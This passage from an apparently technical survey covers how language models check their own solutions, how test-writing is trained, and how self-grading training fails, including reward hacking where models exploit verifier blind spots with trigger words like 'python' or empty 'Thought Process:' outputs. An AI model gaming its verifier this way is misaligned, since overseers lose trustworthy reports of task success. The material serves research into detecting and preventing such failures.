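They tolerate so many false rejections because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better, but a false acceptance can end the search with a wrong proof. The same jury that overrated Problems 3 and 6 produced the labels for this test, so the real false acceptance rate could be higher than 1.1%.

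The strict rule accepted 25 of the 300 proofs. The jury gave full marks to 23 of them and took one point off another for a formality. The remaining proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had judged that proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

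## Code and agents that can run their own checks

A model that can execute code can check its solution by writing tests, running the program, opening the files it produced and reading the output. This can expose errors that the model would miss by only reading the solution. In one task from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that $n+m=m+n$. Its first version looked finished, but the proof checker Coq reported an error on line 13, where the model had applied an assumption in the wrong direction. The model fixed the line and the proof compiled.

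When the task is to produce a Coq proof that compiles, running Coq shows whether the model succeeded. Usually, though, the model has to decide what to run and what the right result would be, so the check can be wrong as well as the verdict. A test with a wrong expected output leads to a false rejection, and a test that omits an important case leads to a false acceptance.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem, in which a function fails only when it receives an empty list. The model overlooks this case, changes how the function handles non-empty lists, and writes a test that uses only those. The program passes the test, but the bug remains. More tests from the same model may not help, because the oversight that led to the wrong fix also affects the tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed attempts at engineering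 simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the calculation meant to check it shared an untested assumption or an error.

### How often agents catch their own errors

Luo and colleagues studied terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Ten models attempted the 89 tasks of a benchmark called TerminalBench 2.1 three times each. To evaluate a check, one has to know both what it showed and whether the solution was correct at that moment, so the researchers reconstructed that moment:

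1. Three language models read the record of each attempt and find the command that first completed a solution. They also note whether the agent then checked the solution and whether its first round of checks showed an error.
2. A program replays the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment.
3. The benchmark's official evaluator, an automatic checker that the agent can't consult, labels the replayed solution as correct or wrong. It also labels the agent's final solution.

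The table gives the results, averaged over the ten models.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that the agent checks | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Attempted checks that give a usable result | 99.4% | 98.8–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks show an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Solutions with a reported error that really are wrong | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
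| Correct solutions that pass the checks | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Solutions passing the checks that really are correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors that the agent goes on to repair | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

Agents check their work almost every time, although their instructions don't tell them to. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 are correct and 68 are wrong. The checks pass about 29 of the correct ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so a solution that passes is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The checks reveal errors in the other 42 wrong solutions, and the agent fixes about 21 of those.

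Stronger agents caught a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 69.8%. The errors a strong model still makes are probably harder to notice. But the solutions GPT-5.5 passed were more often correct (64.2%, against 29.8% for Qwen3.5-9B), because it got 49.2% of its first solutions right and Qwen3.5-9B got only 12.0% right. The worked example with 1,000 solutions showed the same effect.

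Luo and colleagues stress that repair rate and final accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 across models. This is partly to be expected, because successful repairs count towards final accuracy and a model that is good at solving tasks should also be good at fixing failed solutions.

The labels for the checks are imperfect. On 20 records that people had reviewed, the three judging models labelled between 77% and 87% of the records entirely correctly, though the study mostly relied on agreement between at least two of them. The study also told the judges to count an error as detected if the output plainly showed it, even if the agent didn't notice it at first. The agents may therefore have recognised fewer than 61% of their errors, and some of the "failed repairs" may be errors they never noticed.

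### Learning to check from a stronger model

Luo and colleagues then trained agents to check and repair their solutions better. If a weaker model were trained to imitate a stronger model doing whole tasks, its training examples would include checks of only the stronger model's solutions, not its own.

In their method, student-conditioned verification distillation, the student works on the task until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment with the same history. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The researchers keep the attempt only if the final result passes the official evaluator, and they delete the temporary instruction. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's part by minimising

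$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_c}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,\tau_{<t})\Big],$$

where $x$ is the task, $t_c$ is the moment of the handover, $a_t$ is the teacher's action at step $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before it. The student's own work is part of $\tau_{<t}$ but adds nothing to the loss, like the failed attempts in S²R's training examples.

The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on about 7,500 tasks each and used the same tasks for full imitation. They also tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bug fixes in real software projects and was not among the training tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over three runs.

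| Model | Training | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6 | 62.0 |
| | Full imitation | 27.7 | 36.1 |
| | Student's solution, teacher's checks | 36.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4 | 70.5 |
| | Full imitation | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| | Student's solution, teacher's checks | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2 | 65.7 |
| | Full imitation | 45.3 | 53.5 |
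| | Student's solution, teacher's checks | 49.8 | 70.0 |

The new method beat full imitation on TerminalBench by 4.5 to 8.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, full imitation made every model worse, in one case by 26 points. With the new method, the smallest model lost 2.2 points and the other two improved, so the benefit carried over to a different kind of programming task, though not reliably.

The advantage over full imitation averages 7.1 points across the three models, and better checking explains only part of it. Accuracy before and after the checking stage implies that about 3 points come from what happens after the first complete solution and about 4 from better first solutions. The improvement in first solutions is surprising because the loss never covers writing them. It resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that practice at giving verdicts can improve solving.

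Another experiment varied which model wrote the solution before the teacher took over, and again trained only on the teacher's part. Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% with its own solutions and 29.2% with the teacher's. Solutions from the two larger Qwen models gave 31.5% and 31.8%, but those results varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so the student's own solutions may be no better than those of a related model.

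The method needs a stronger teacher, so it offers no obvious way to improve the strongest model available. It also needs an official evaluator to discard failed attempts, because GLM-5.2's checks exposed only 53.8% of the errors in its own first solutions. If the teacher misses an error in the student's work, the attempt usually fails and is kept out of the training data.

### Rewarding tests that tell programs apart

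Reinforcement learning can train a model to write better tests without a teacher. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, a method in which one model learns both to program and to write tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the training system runs every program on every test. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests that come with the problem. CURE therefore needs trusted tests for training, but no reference program.

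A generated test earns one point for every wrong program that fails it, provided that all the correct programs pass. If any correct program fails, the test instead loses one point for every wrong program that passes. Suppose that three of eight programs are correct:

| Generated test | Correct programs that pass (of 3) | Wrong programs that pass (of 5) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and demanding | 3 | 1 | +4 |
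| Right but too easy | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong, but some programs make the same mistake | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong, and no program gives the expected output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depended only on whether all correct programs pass, the first two tests would earn the same reward, and the model could get it by writing trivial tests.

The reward comes from an analysis of how tests help to choose among programs. Suppose that the chosen program is the one that passes the most tests. Let $u$ be the probability that a generated test is right, $a$ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and $b$ the probability that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

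$$\mu=u(1-a)-(1-u)b.$$

With $u=0.8$, $a=0.4$ and $b=0.1$, the lead is 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46, and with enough tests the correct program almost certainly wins. But if the model misreads the problem most of the time, perhaps only 20% of its tests are right ($u=0.2$) and a wrong program passes 60% of the wrong ones ($b=0.6$). With $a$ still at 0.4, the lead becomes 0.12 − 0.48 = −0.36, and more tests make the wrong program more likely to win.

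CURE improved Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on five programming benchmarks. On average, the share of their tests that were correct rose from 34% to 71%, and single-attempt accuracy rose from 33.0% to 38.3%. When the models wrote 16 programs and used 16 tests to choose one, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 49.8%. Choosing by tests added 7.9 points before training and 11.5 after it, so better selection accounts for only 3.6 points of the 8.9-point gain. That is a small improvement given that the share of correct tests more than doubled, perhaps because many correct tests are too easy to distinguish good programs from bad ones. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-4B, which already reasoned at length before answering, and its accuracy with selection rose by less than 2 points.

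### Testing and revising in one conversation

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write a program, write tests for it, read the results and revise the program, up to three times in training. The reward for a set of tests is the share that a reference program passes. This rewards correct tests whether or not they catch wrong programs, so an easy test gets the same reward as a demanding one.

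Two features of the training compensate for this. Tests also earn reward for any improvement they prompt in the next program. The reward for tests doesn't count towards the program before them, which removes the incentive to write trivial programs that are easy to test.

During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, the best version solved 36.9% of problems with its first program, 39.5% after three rounds and 42.4% after 19 rounds. The same base model reached 36.5% when trained to answer in a single attempt, so nearly all the gain came from testing and revising.

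Running tests and revising contributed much more to this than the separate reward for writing good tests. In a comparison on another base model, training to answer in one go gave 33.9%. Training to run tests and revise gave 37.5% when only the final program was rewarded, and 38.0% when the individual programs and tests were rewarded too.

### Separating the tester from the programmer

CURE and ReVeal score programs on trusted tests. A model rewarded for passing its own tests could increase its reward by writing easy ones. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding one model for writing programs that pass the tests and a separate model for writing tests that those programs fail. A reference program screens out invalid tests, so the second model isn't rewarded for writing impossible ones.

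The tester can read the program it is trying to break. In one problem, the program must find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An early program passed the human-written tests but could report the same set more than once. The tester learned to try lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which expose the bug.

Models trained against this tester wrote slightly more accurate code than models trained on human-written tests. Average accuracy was 57.0% against 56.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 70.7% against 70.4% for one with 7 billion. When the tester couldn't read the program, the smaller model reached 55.0%. *ATGen* (2025) also trains a tester adversarially, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) pairs a tester that reads the program with a model that repairs it.

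In ExecCritic, a tester model is given the bug report and the faulty code, but not the attempted repair, and writes a test. The test must fail on the faulty code, which rules out tests that any code would pass. A second model, the repairer, then tries to write code that passes this test, which it can't change. Both models start from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The tester is first trained to imitate a stronger model, then trained by reinforcement learning. It gets a reward only if its test fails on the faulty code and passes on a reference repair. The reward is larger if the test also separates correct repairs from wrong ones, measured as the average of the share of correct repairs it accepts and the share of wrong repairs it rejects.

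The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with tests from different sources.

| Source of the test | Untrained repairer | Trained repairer |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained tester | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained tester | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| One of the official tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Tests from the untrained model did more harm than good, because the repairer changed its work to satisfy them. Only 22.2% of these tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair. Training raised this share to 62.2% and made the tests useful. The full trained system scored 11.4 points higher than the untrained repairer without tests. Training the repairer added 7.1 of those points, and using the trained tester's tests added the other 4.3.

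Tao and colleagues point out that even if the tester doesn't see the repair, its errors aren't independent of those made by the model writing the repair, since both can misread the bug report in the same way. Incomplete tests also remain a problem for stronger models. When GPT-5.6 wrote both the tests and the repairs, its tests added 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.7 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where feedback from official tests added 11.8. A typical bug in SWE-bench Pro has three official tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, so a generated test that covers one behaviour probably leaves others unchecked.

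## How training goes wrong when a model grades itself

A model that grades its own solutions may be able to raise its reward by approving more of them, without having to write easy tests. Whether this works depends on how its verdicts are used to calculate the reward.

Two different training setups are called self-verification, and they fail in different ways. In RISE and most other joint methods, an automatic checker determines the reward for the solution, and the model's verdict on that solution earns a reward only when it matches the correctness label. In the other setup, the verdict itself is the reward for the solution, usually because the task has no automatic checker.

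### Why leniency pays

As before, let $p$ be the solver's accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If acceptance is the reward, the solver earns on average

$$R=pa+(1-p)b.$$

Suppose a model solves a fraction $p=0.6$ of problems, and accepts a fraction $a=0.9$ of its correct solutions and $b=0.4$ of its wrong ones. If the reward is the fraction of solutions it accepts, the reward is 0.70. Raising the solve rate by ten percentage points increases the reward to 0.75, while raising both acceptance rates by ten points instead increases it to 0.80. In general, raising $p$ by $\delta$ adds $(a-b)\delta$ to the reward, while raising both $a$ and $b$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta$. Since $a-b$ can't exceed 1, accepting more solutions of both kinds always increases the reward at least as much as raising the solve rate by the same amount.

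When outside labels determine the verdict's reward, the average reward is $pa+(1-p)(1-b)$. The same extra leniency changes this average by $(2p-1)\delta$, which is zero when half of the solutions are correct, so balanced data remove the incentive to be lenient.

Training a solver against a separate, fixed verifier can teach it to produce solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts, but the verifier itself stays the same. When the two share weights, every update to the solver also changes the verifier.

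Standard GRPO encourages leniency less directly than this arithmetic suggests. It treats each reward as a fixed number, so a verifier that becomes equally lenient towards a whole group gives no solution an advantage. If the model trains only on the solution's tokens, its verdicts change only as a side effect, but nothing in training corrects them either. Once the verifier approves every solution in a group, the solver learns nothing from that group.

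### Rubrics as rewards

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this on instruction following, where a response often meets some requirements and misses others. For example, a rubric for the prompt "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'." has three items: the number of bullet points, their subject and the forbidden word. The verifier answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is the share of yeses, so a response with two yeses earns 2/3.

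Averaging over rubric items makes the reward less noisy. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 1/4, and the average of $K$ independent verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. With six items, a typical rubric length here, the largest possible standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. The reduction is smaller if the verifier's errors on different items are positively correlated. However, partial credit also rewards responses that fail the instruction as a whole.

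The researchers trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on prompts whose requirements a program can check. They used that program only to measure results on IFEval, not for training. At first the verifier was a separate model. The table shows IFEval scores after 200 training steps. The score before training was 73.9%.

| Author of the rubrics | GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
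|---|---|---|
| Command R7B itself | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training on the program's own checks gave 87.2%. With the smaller verifier, a poor rubric lowered the result by over seven points, while the two verifiers differed by only 1.6 points when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rubrics. Judging item by item also mattered most with the smaller verifier, giving 84.2% after 500 steps, compared with 80.8% for a single verdict on the whole response. With the larger verifier, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0%.

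### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B on its own grades, using the same weights to write responses and to grade them. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its reward improved. The verifier came to approve almost every item of every response, a failure they call always-yes collapse.

When the untrained Command R7B served as a fixed verifier, the solver scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. The model's judgments were therefore too poor to improve the solver, but they did no harm while the verifier stayed fixed. The runs differ in length, so comparing them isn't a clean test of sharing weights, but it suggests that most of the 19-point loss came from the verifier changing during training.

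The repaired method, Soft-SVeRL, adds four things:

- **Several votes.** The verifier judges each item three or eight times, which makes the reward less random.
- **Labelled anchors.** The model also trains as a verifier on examples whose true labels are known, so that outside labels partly determine what counts as a yes.
- **Replay.** Recent responses join the verifier's training data, labelled by the verifier's own votes. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Items in between get no label.
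- **A penalty on approvals.** If a response fails at least one item, training lowers the rate of yes votes on all its items that received any.

The objective combines the solver's reward, the verifier's training and the penalty:

$$J=J_{\text{solve}}+\lambda_v J_{\text{verify}}-\lambda_p J_{\text{yes}}.$$

The penalty also discourages correct yes votes. If a response has three good bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word "travel", it should get a yes on the first two items, but the penalty pushes those votes down too. This probably explains why a smaller penalty worked better.

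| Training for 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Anchors, three votes, $\lambda_p=0.5$ | 74.8% |
| Anchors, three votes, $\lambda_p=0.1$ | 75.6% |
| The same with replay | 76.3% |
| The same with replay and eight votes | 77.0% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so differences of about a point between neighbouring rows could be noise. All four trained versions use both the anchors and the penalty, so these runs can't show whether either would be enough alone. The remedies clearly allow some learning from self-grading, but the runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse took up to 400, so they are too short to show that the remedies prevent collapse for good.

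Training with a stronger outside verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, brought the same model to 84.0% after 200 steps and 85.0% after 500, compared with 77.0% for self-grading. Self-grading's shorter training may explain some of the gap, but it isn't clear that it explains most of it, since the outside verifier had added ten points by step 200 and self-grading had added three by step 100. Self-grading also needed labelled examples and used rubrics from a stronger model. Its main advantage is that no second model has to run during training.

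### Finding blind spots and making new ones

A verifier can fail because the solver finds mistakes that the verifier already overlooks, or because training changes the verifier. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) separated these causes in models that can both generate images and judge whether an image matches its prompt. The reward was the model's own score for "yes, it matches". Five runs took that score from a frozen copy of the judging weights, and another five took it from the weights being trained.

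Rewards rose with both the frozen judge and the shared one, while separate scoring models rated the images worse. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, the score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. Most of the decline therefore didn't require the judge to change. The images remained varied and looked normal, but they got details of the prompt wrong, such as showing a van instead of a truck.

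To measure changes in the judge, Chen and Pan collected pairs of good and bad images before training and had the judge score them again at every checkpoint. The shared judge's ability to rank good images above bad ones fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because it was not updated, but it also became unreliable on new images. As the generator moved away from its starting point, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

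Retraining the judge on current images it had labeled itself helped only briefly. The correlation recovered in each of five rounds, but its peak fell every time, from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. Soft-SVeRL's replay could have the same problem because it also uses the verifier's own labels, though the true labels in its anchors may limit the damage.

Freezing the judge after 250 steps and using outside scorers in its place on one image in 16 raised GenEval from 49.5% before training to 54.4%. Freezing the judge alone left it at 44.9%. Using the outside scorers on every image gave only 51.5%, apparently because the generator then optimized for those scorers. These are image models that output a score rather than a written verdict, so the numbers may not carry over to text. For both images and text, though, a verifier that changes during training is a different problem from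 one that the solver learns to exploit.

### Delay, stall or collapse

A fixed verifier with a consistent flaw is easier to study than one that changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately built errors into an otherwise perfect verifier.

False rejections only delayed learning, even when they followed a rule. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

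Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances did lasting harm if the model could learn to trigger them. With a perfect checker, the model's final accuracy was 85.6%. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model began its responses with that word and stopped improving, finishing at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%.

The two words differ in the habits that come with them. A response that starts with "Certainly" usually continues with ordinary working. One that mentions Python tends to contain code, which nothing executes, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger $t$:

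$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of those responses and $A^*$ is the advantage under the perfect checker. If two of four responses are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so a trigger that appears only in the wrong ones has $C=-1$. In experiments with many three-token triggers, common triggers with a negative $C$ led to collapse, and common ones with a positive $C$ mostly led to a stall. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ usually died out before the model could exploit them.

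The checker's error rate before training doesn't predict how badly training will go wrong. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side, and training stalled. Accepting only answers on one side halved the range and reduced the checker's errors at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the one-sided range pushed answers steadily in one direction.

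Using a perfect checker for some of the training steps helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn a stall into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the steps graded by the perfect checker.

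Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model judge easily misled by phrases that introduce reasoning. After training with that judge, 94% of the solver's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Training that judge to reject the phrases it had wrongly accepted prevented such collapses, but a new search found other phrases that it wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

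### Verifiers that err on the generous side

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests flaws closer to those of real rubrics. In its task, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model has to say which features determined the decision. A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers could train the model with a flawed verifier and still know the true score of every response. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

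| Verifier used for training | Reward at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Has one access rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 1.00 | 0.865 |

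The verifier in the second row can't penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one run, the number of features it cited rose from about five to almost nine. The third verifier gave full marks to any response that stated the right decision, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

The reward level is a poor guide to which runs went wrong. The language model judge gave perfect marks and the verifier with a missing rule gave low marks, but neither did measurable harm. Group-based training mostly uses the ranking of responses, and both verifiers ranked them nearly correctly.

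Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a verifier before training on it. The audit uses pairs of responses with known true scores and records how often the verifier ranks the worse one higher, counting ties as half. The verifier that checked only the decision had an error rate of 0.504, no better than chance, and the one that checked for sufficient features had an error rate of 0.208. The audit also records whether the verifier scores too high or too low on average. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

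Ten further runs with different software, models and settings reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. Training on the second verifier always led to a lower final score than training on the exact one, and the gap was clear in seven runs. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations the researchers tested explains why it was smaller.

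### Loops that confirm themselves

A model can also grade itself without giving a verdict, if training rewards each attempt that matches its most common answer. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and is wrong every time. Its most common answer is 18, which it gives twice. Training wrongly rewards those two attempts and correctly gives the other six nothing, which makes 18 more common. Once seven of the eight answers are 18, seven of the eight rewards are wrong, but the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.875.

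Gupta and Joshi report both stages. At the start of one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered and few matched the majority. In a longer run elsewhere, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Rewarding agreement with the majority can work on small sets of problems, where it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, but training on large sets eventually collapsed.

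A small amount of outside information helps a lot here too. In one study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not at random. In another, checking majority answers with a Lean proof gave an average score of 35.4, compared with 35.6 for training on true labels.

### Signs to watch for, and what helps

The logs of a training run can't in general show that a verifier is accepting wrong solutions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct solution. Two tasks can have the same prompts, model and verifier, even though every accepted solution is right in one task and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so the logs look the same for both tasks, and an alarm based on them would go off equally often.

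In one experiment, a small model had to replace digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the audits to make the errors less likely, 95.2% were correct. The task was favourable because the model had already learned to produce correct answers some of the time.

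Anyone training a model on its own verdicts therefore needs some solutions with trusted labels. Having the verifier judge a fixed set of these at regular intervals shows whether it has changed. If the solver has found kinds of errors that the verifier misses, false acceptances will rise on newly labelled solutions from the current solver but not on the fixed set. False acceptances and false rejections need to be counted separately, because a verifier can become more lenient without its overall accuracy falling. The measured rate of false acceptance has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points with 100 wrong solutions, and up to five with 400.

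Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against a model exploiting false acceptances during reinforcement learning. Each study covered only one task or a few models, so the evidence for most of these defences is limited.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always-yes collapse | Approval rate nears 100%, and the verifier accepts more wrong solutions in the fixed set | Anchors, replay, votes and a penalty on approvals took Dash and colleagues' model to 77.0%, but only over 100 steps |
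| Exploited blind spot | Reward rises while held-out accuracy stalls or falls, and a phrase or habit spreads through the outputs | True labels on one step in ten for a stall and one in two for a collapse (Egashira and colleagues) |
| Outdated verifier | False acceptances rise on new solutions but not on the fixed set | Outside scores on one output in 16 worked for images, while self-labelled updates faded (Chen and Pan) |
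| Saturated reward | Nearly all solutions in a group get the same reward | A reward that also checks the reasons reached 0.871 on average, against 0.714 for the decision alone (Arunkumar and colleagues) |
| Self-confirming vote | Attempts agree more often, but held-out accuracy doesn't rise | True labels for a well-chosen 20% of problems (Gupta and Joshi) |
| Always-no collapse | High accuracy on wrong solutions, near zero on correct ones | Equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, which stopped the drift in Yang and colleagues' verifier |

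## Using the trained verifier when answering

Using a verifier to judge a single solution, and withholding that solution if the verdict is bad, takes the least compute. Choosing among several solutions takes more compute because the solver has to write them all. A refinement loop usually takes the most, since every round needs another critique and another solution.

### Answering or abstaining

Suppose that a verifier gives a solution the probability $s$ of being right. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs $c$ and no answer is worth 0, then answering is worth $s-c(1-s)$ on average. The system should answer when

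$$s>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.9. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, and even RLCR's were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. A verifier that gives only a verdict of correct or incorrect has no threshold to adjust, so the user can't raise its precision.

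Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested this kind of rule in a cascade, where a cheap model answers and an expensive one takes over if the verifier rejects the answer. The verifiers were ordinary OpenAI models, separate from the solver. On hard competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 39% of the time. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of Qwen's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5% of them but rejected 46% of all answers.

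Rajput and colleagues count this against the cascade, which then uses the expensive model on nearly half of the problems. But it is a good result for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. The figures imply that about 96% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 61% without the verifier, and that GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the right answers.

A cut-off that suits one solver may not suit its successor. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o-mini as the verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter solver and 55% of the wrong answers from a 14-billion-parameter solver.

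Instead of abstaining, the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a solution, which is how Lu and colleagues obtained their gain from the verifier. Retrying lowers accuracy because the system then answers more of the hard problems. Take the verifier that accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong solutions, and suppose the solver has a 60% chance of being right on half of the problems and a 20% chance on the rest. If the system abstains after a rejection, 60% of its answers are right. If it retries until acceptance, it answers every problem and 57% of its answers are right.

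### Choosing among several solutions

Best-of-N uses only the verifier's scores, and a majority vote uses only the final answers. A verifier-weighted vote combines the two by adding up the scores $s_i$ of all solutions $y_i$ whose final answer $A(y_i)$ is $a$:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,A(y_i)=a}s_i.$$

The three rules can each give a different result. Here are eight invented solutions to the gift-bag problem, including one that doesn't account for the absent guests and gets $32.

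| Answer | Scores | Votes | Sum of scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 24 (correct) | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The majority vote picks 18, a common wrong answer, and best-of-N picks 32 because the verifier badly misjudged one solution. The weighted vote picks the correct answer, 24. It can be right despite one bad score and a common wrong answer, but not if the verifier also scores that wrong answer highly. If the four solutions ending in 18 had scored 0.7 each, their sum of 2.8 would have won.

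When the verifier only accepts or rejects, the weighted vote is a majority vote among accepted solutions. Suppose the verifier accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $b$ of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct and a share $q$ has the most common wrong answer, the correct answer wins with many solutions when $pa>qb$. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, a correct answer found in 20% of solutions beats any wrong answer found in less than 45%. This assumes that the verifier accepts the most common wrong answer no more often than other wrong answers, which is optimistic when the same model writes and verifies the solutions.

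Choosing among finished solutions doesn't help if none of them is right. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the verifier while each solution is still being written. The solver proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution so far is likely to end in a right answer. After five rejected proposals, the system picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. An ordinary majority vote over the finished solutions then decides the answer. This method was more accurate on average than the alternatives tested, including weighted voting. But even under the mildest guidance, the system rejected all five proposals at about 46% of steps, so it often had to use a step it had rejected.

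### Revising after a rejection

Suppose that revising a rejected solution repairs it with probability $f$ if it is wrong and spoils it with probability $h$ if it is correct. Accuracy after one round of a refinement loop is then

$$p'=p+(1-p)(1-b)f-p(1-a)h.$$

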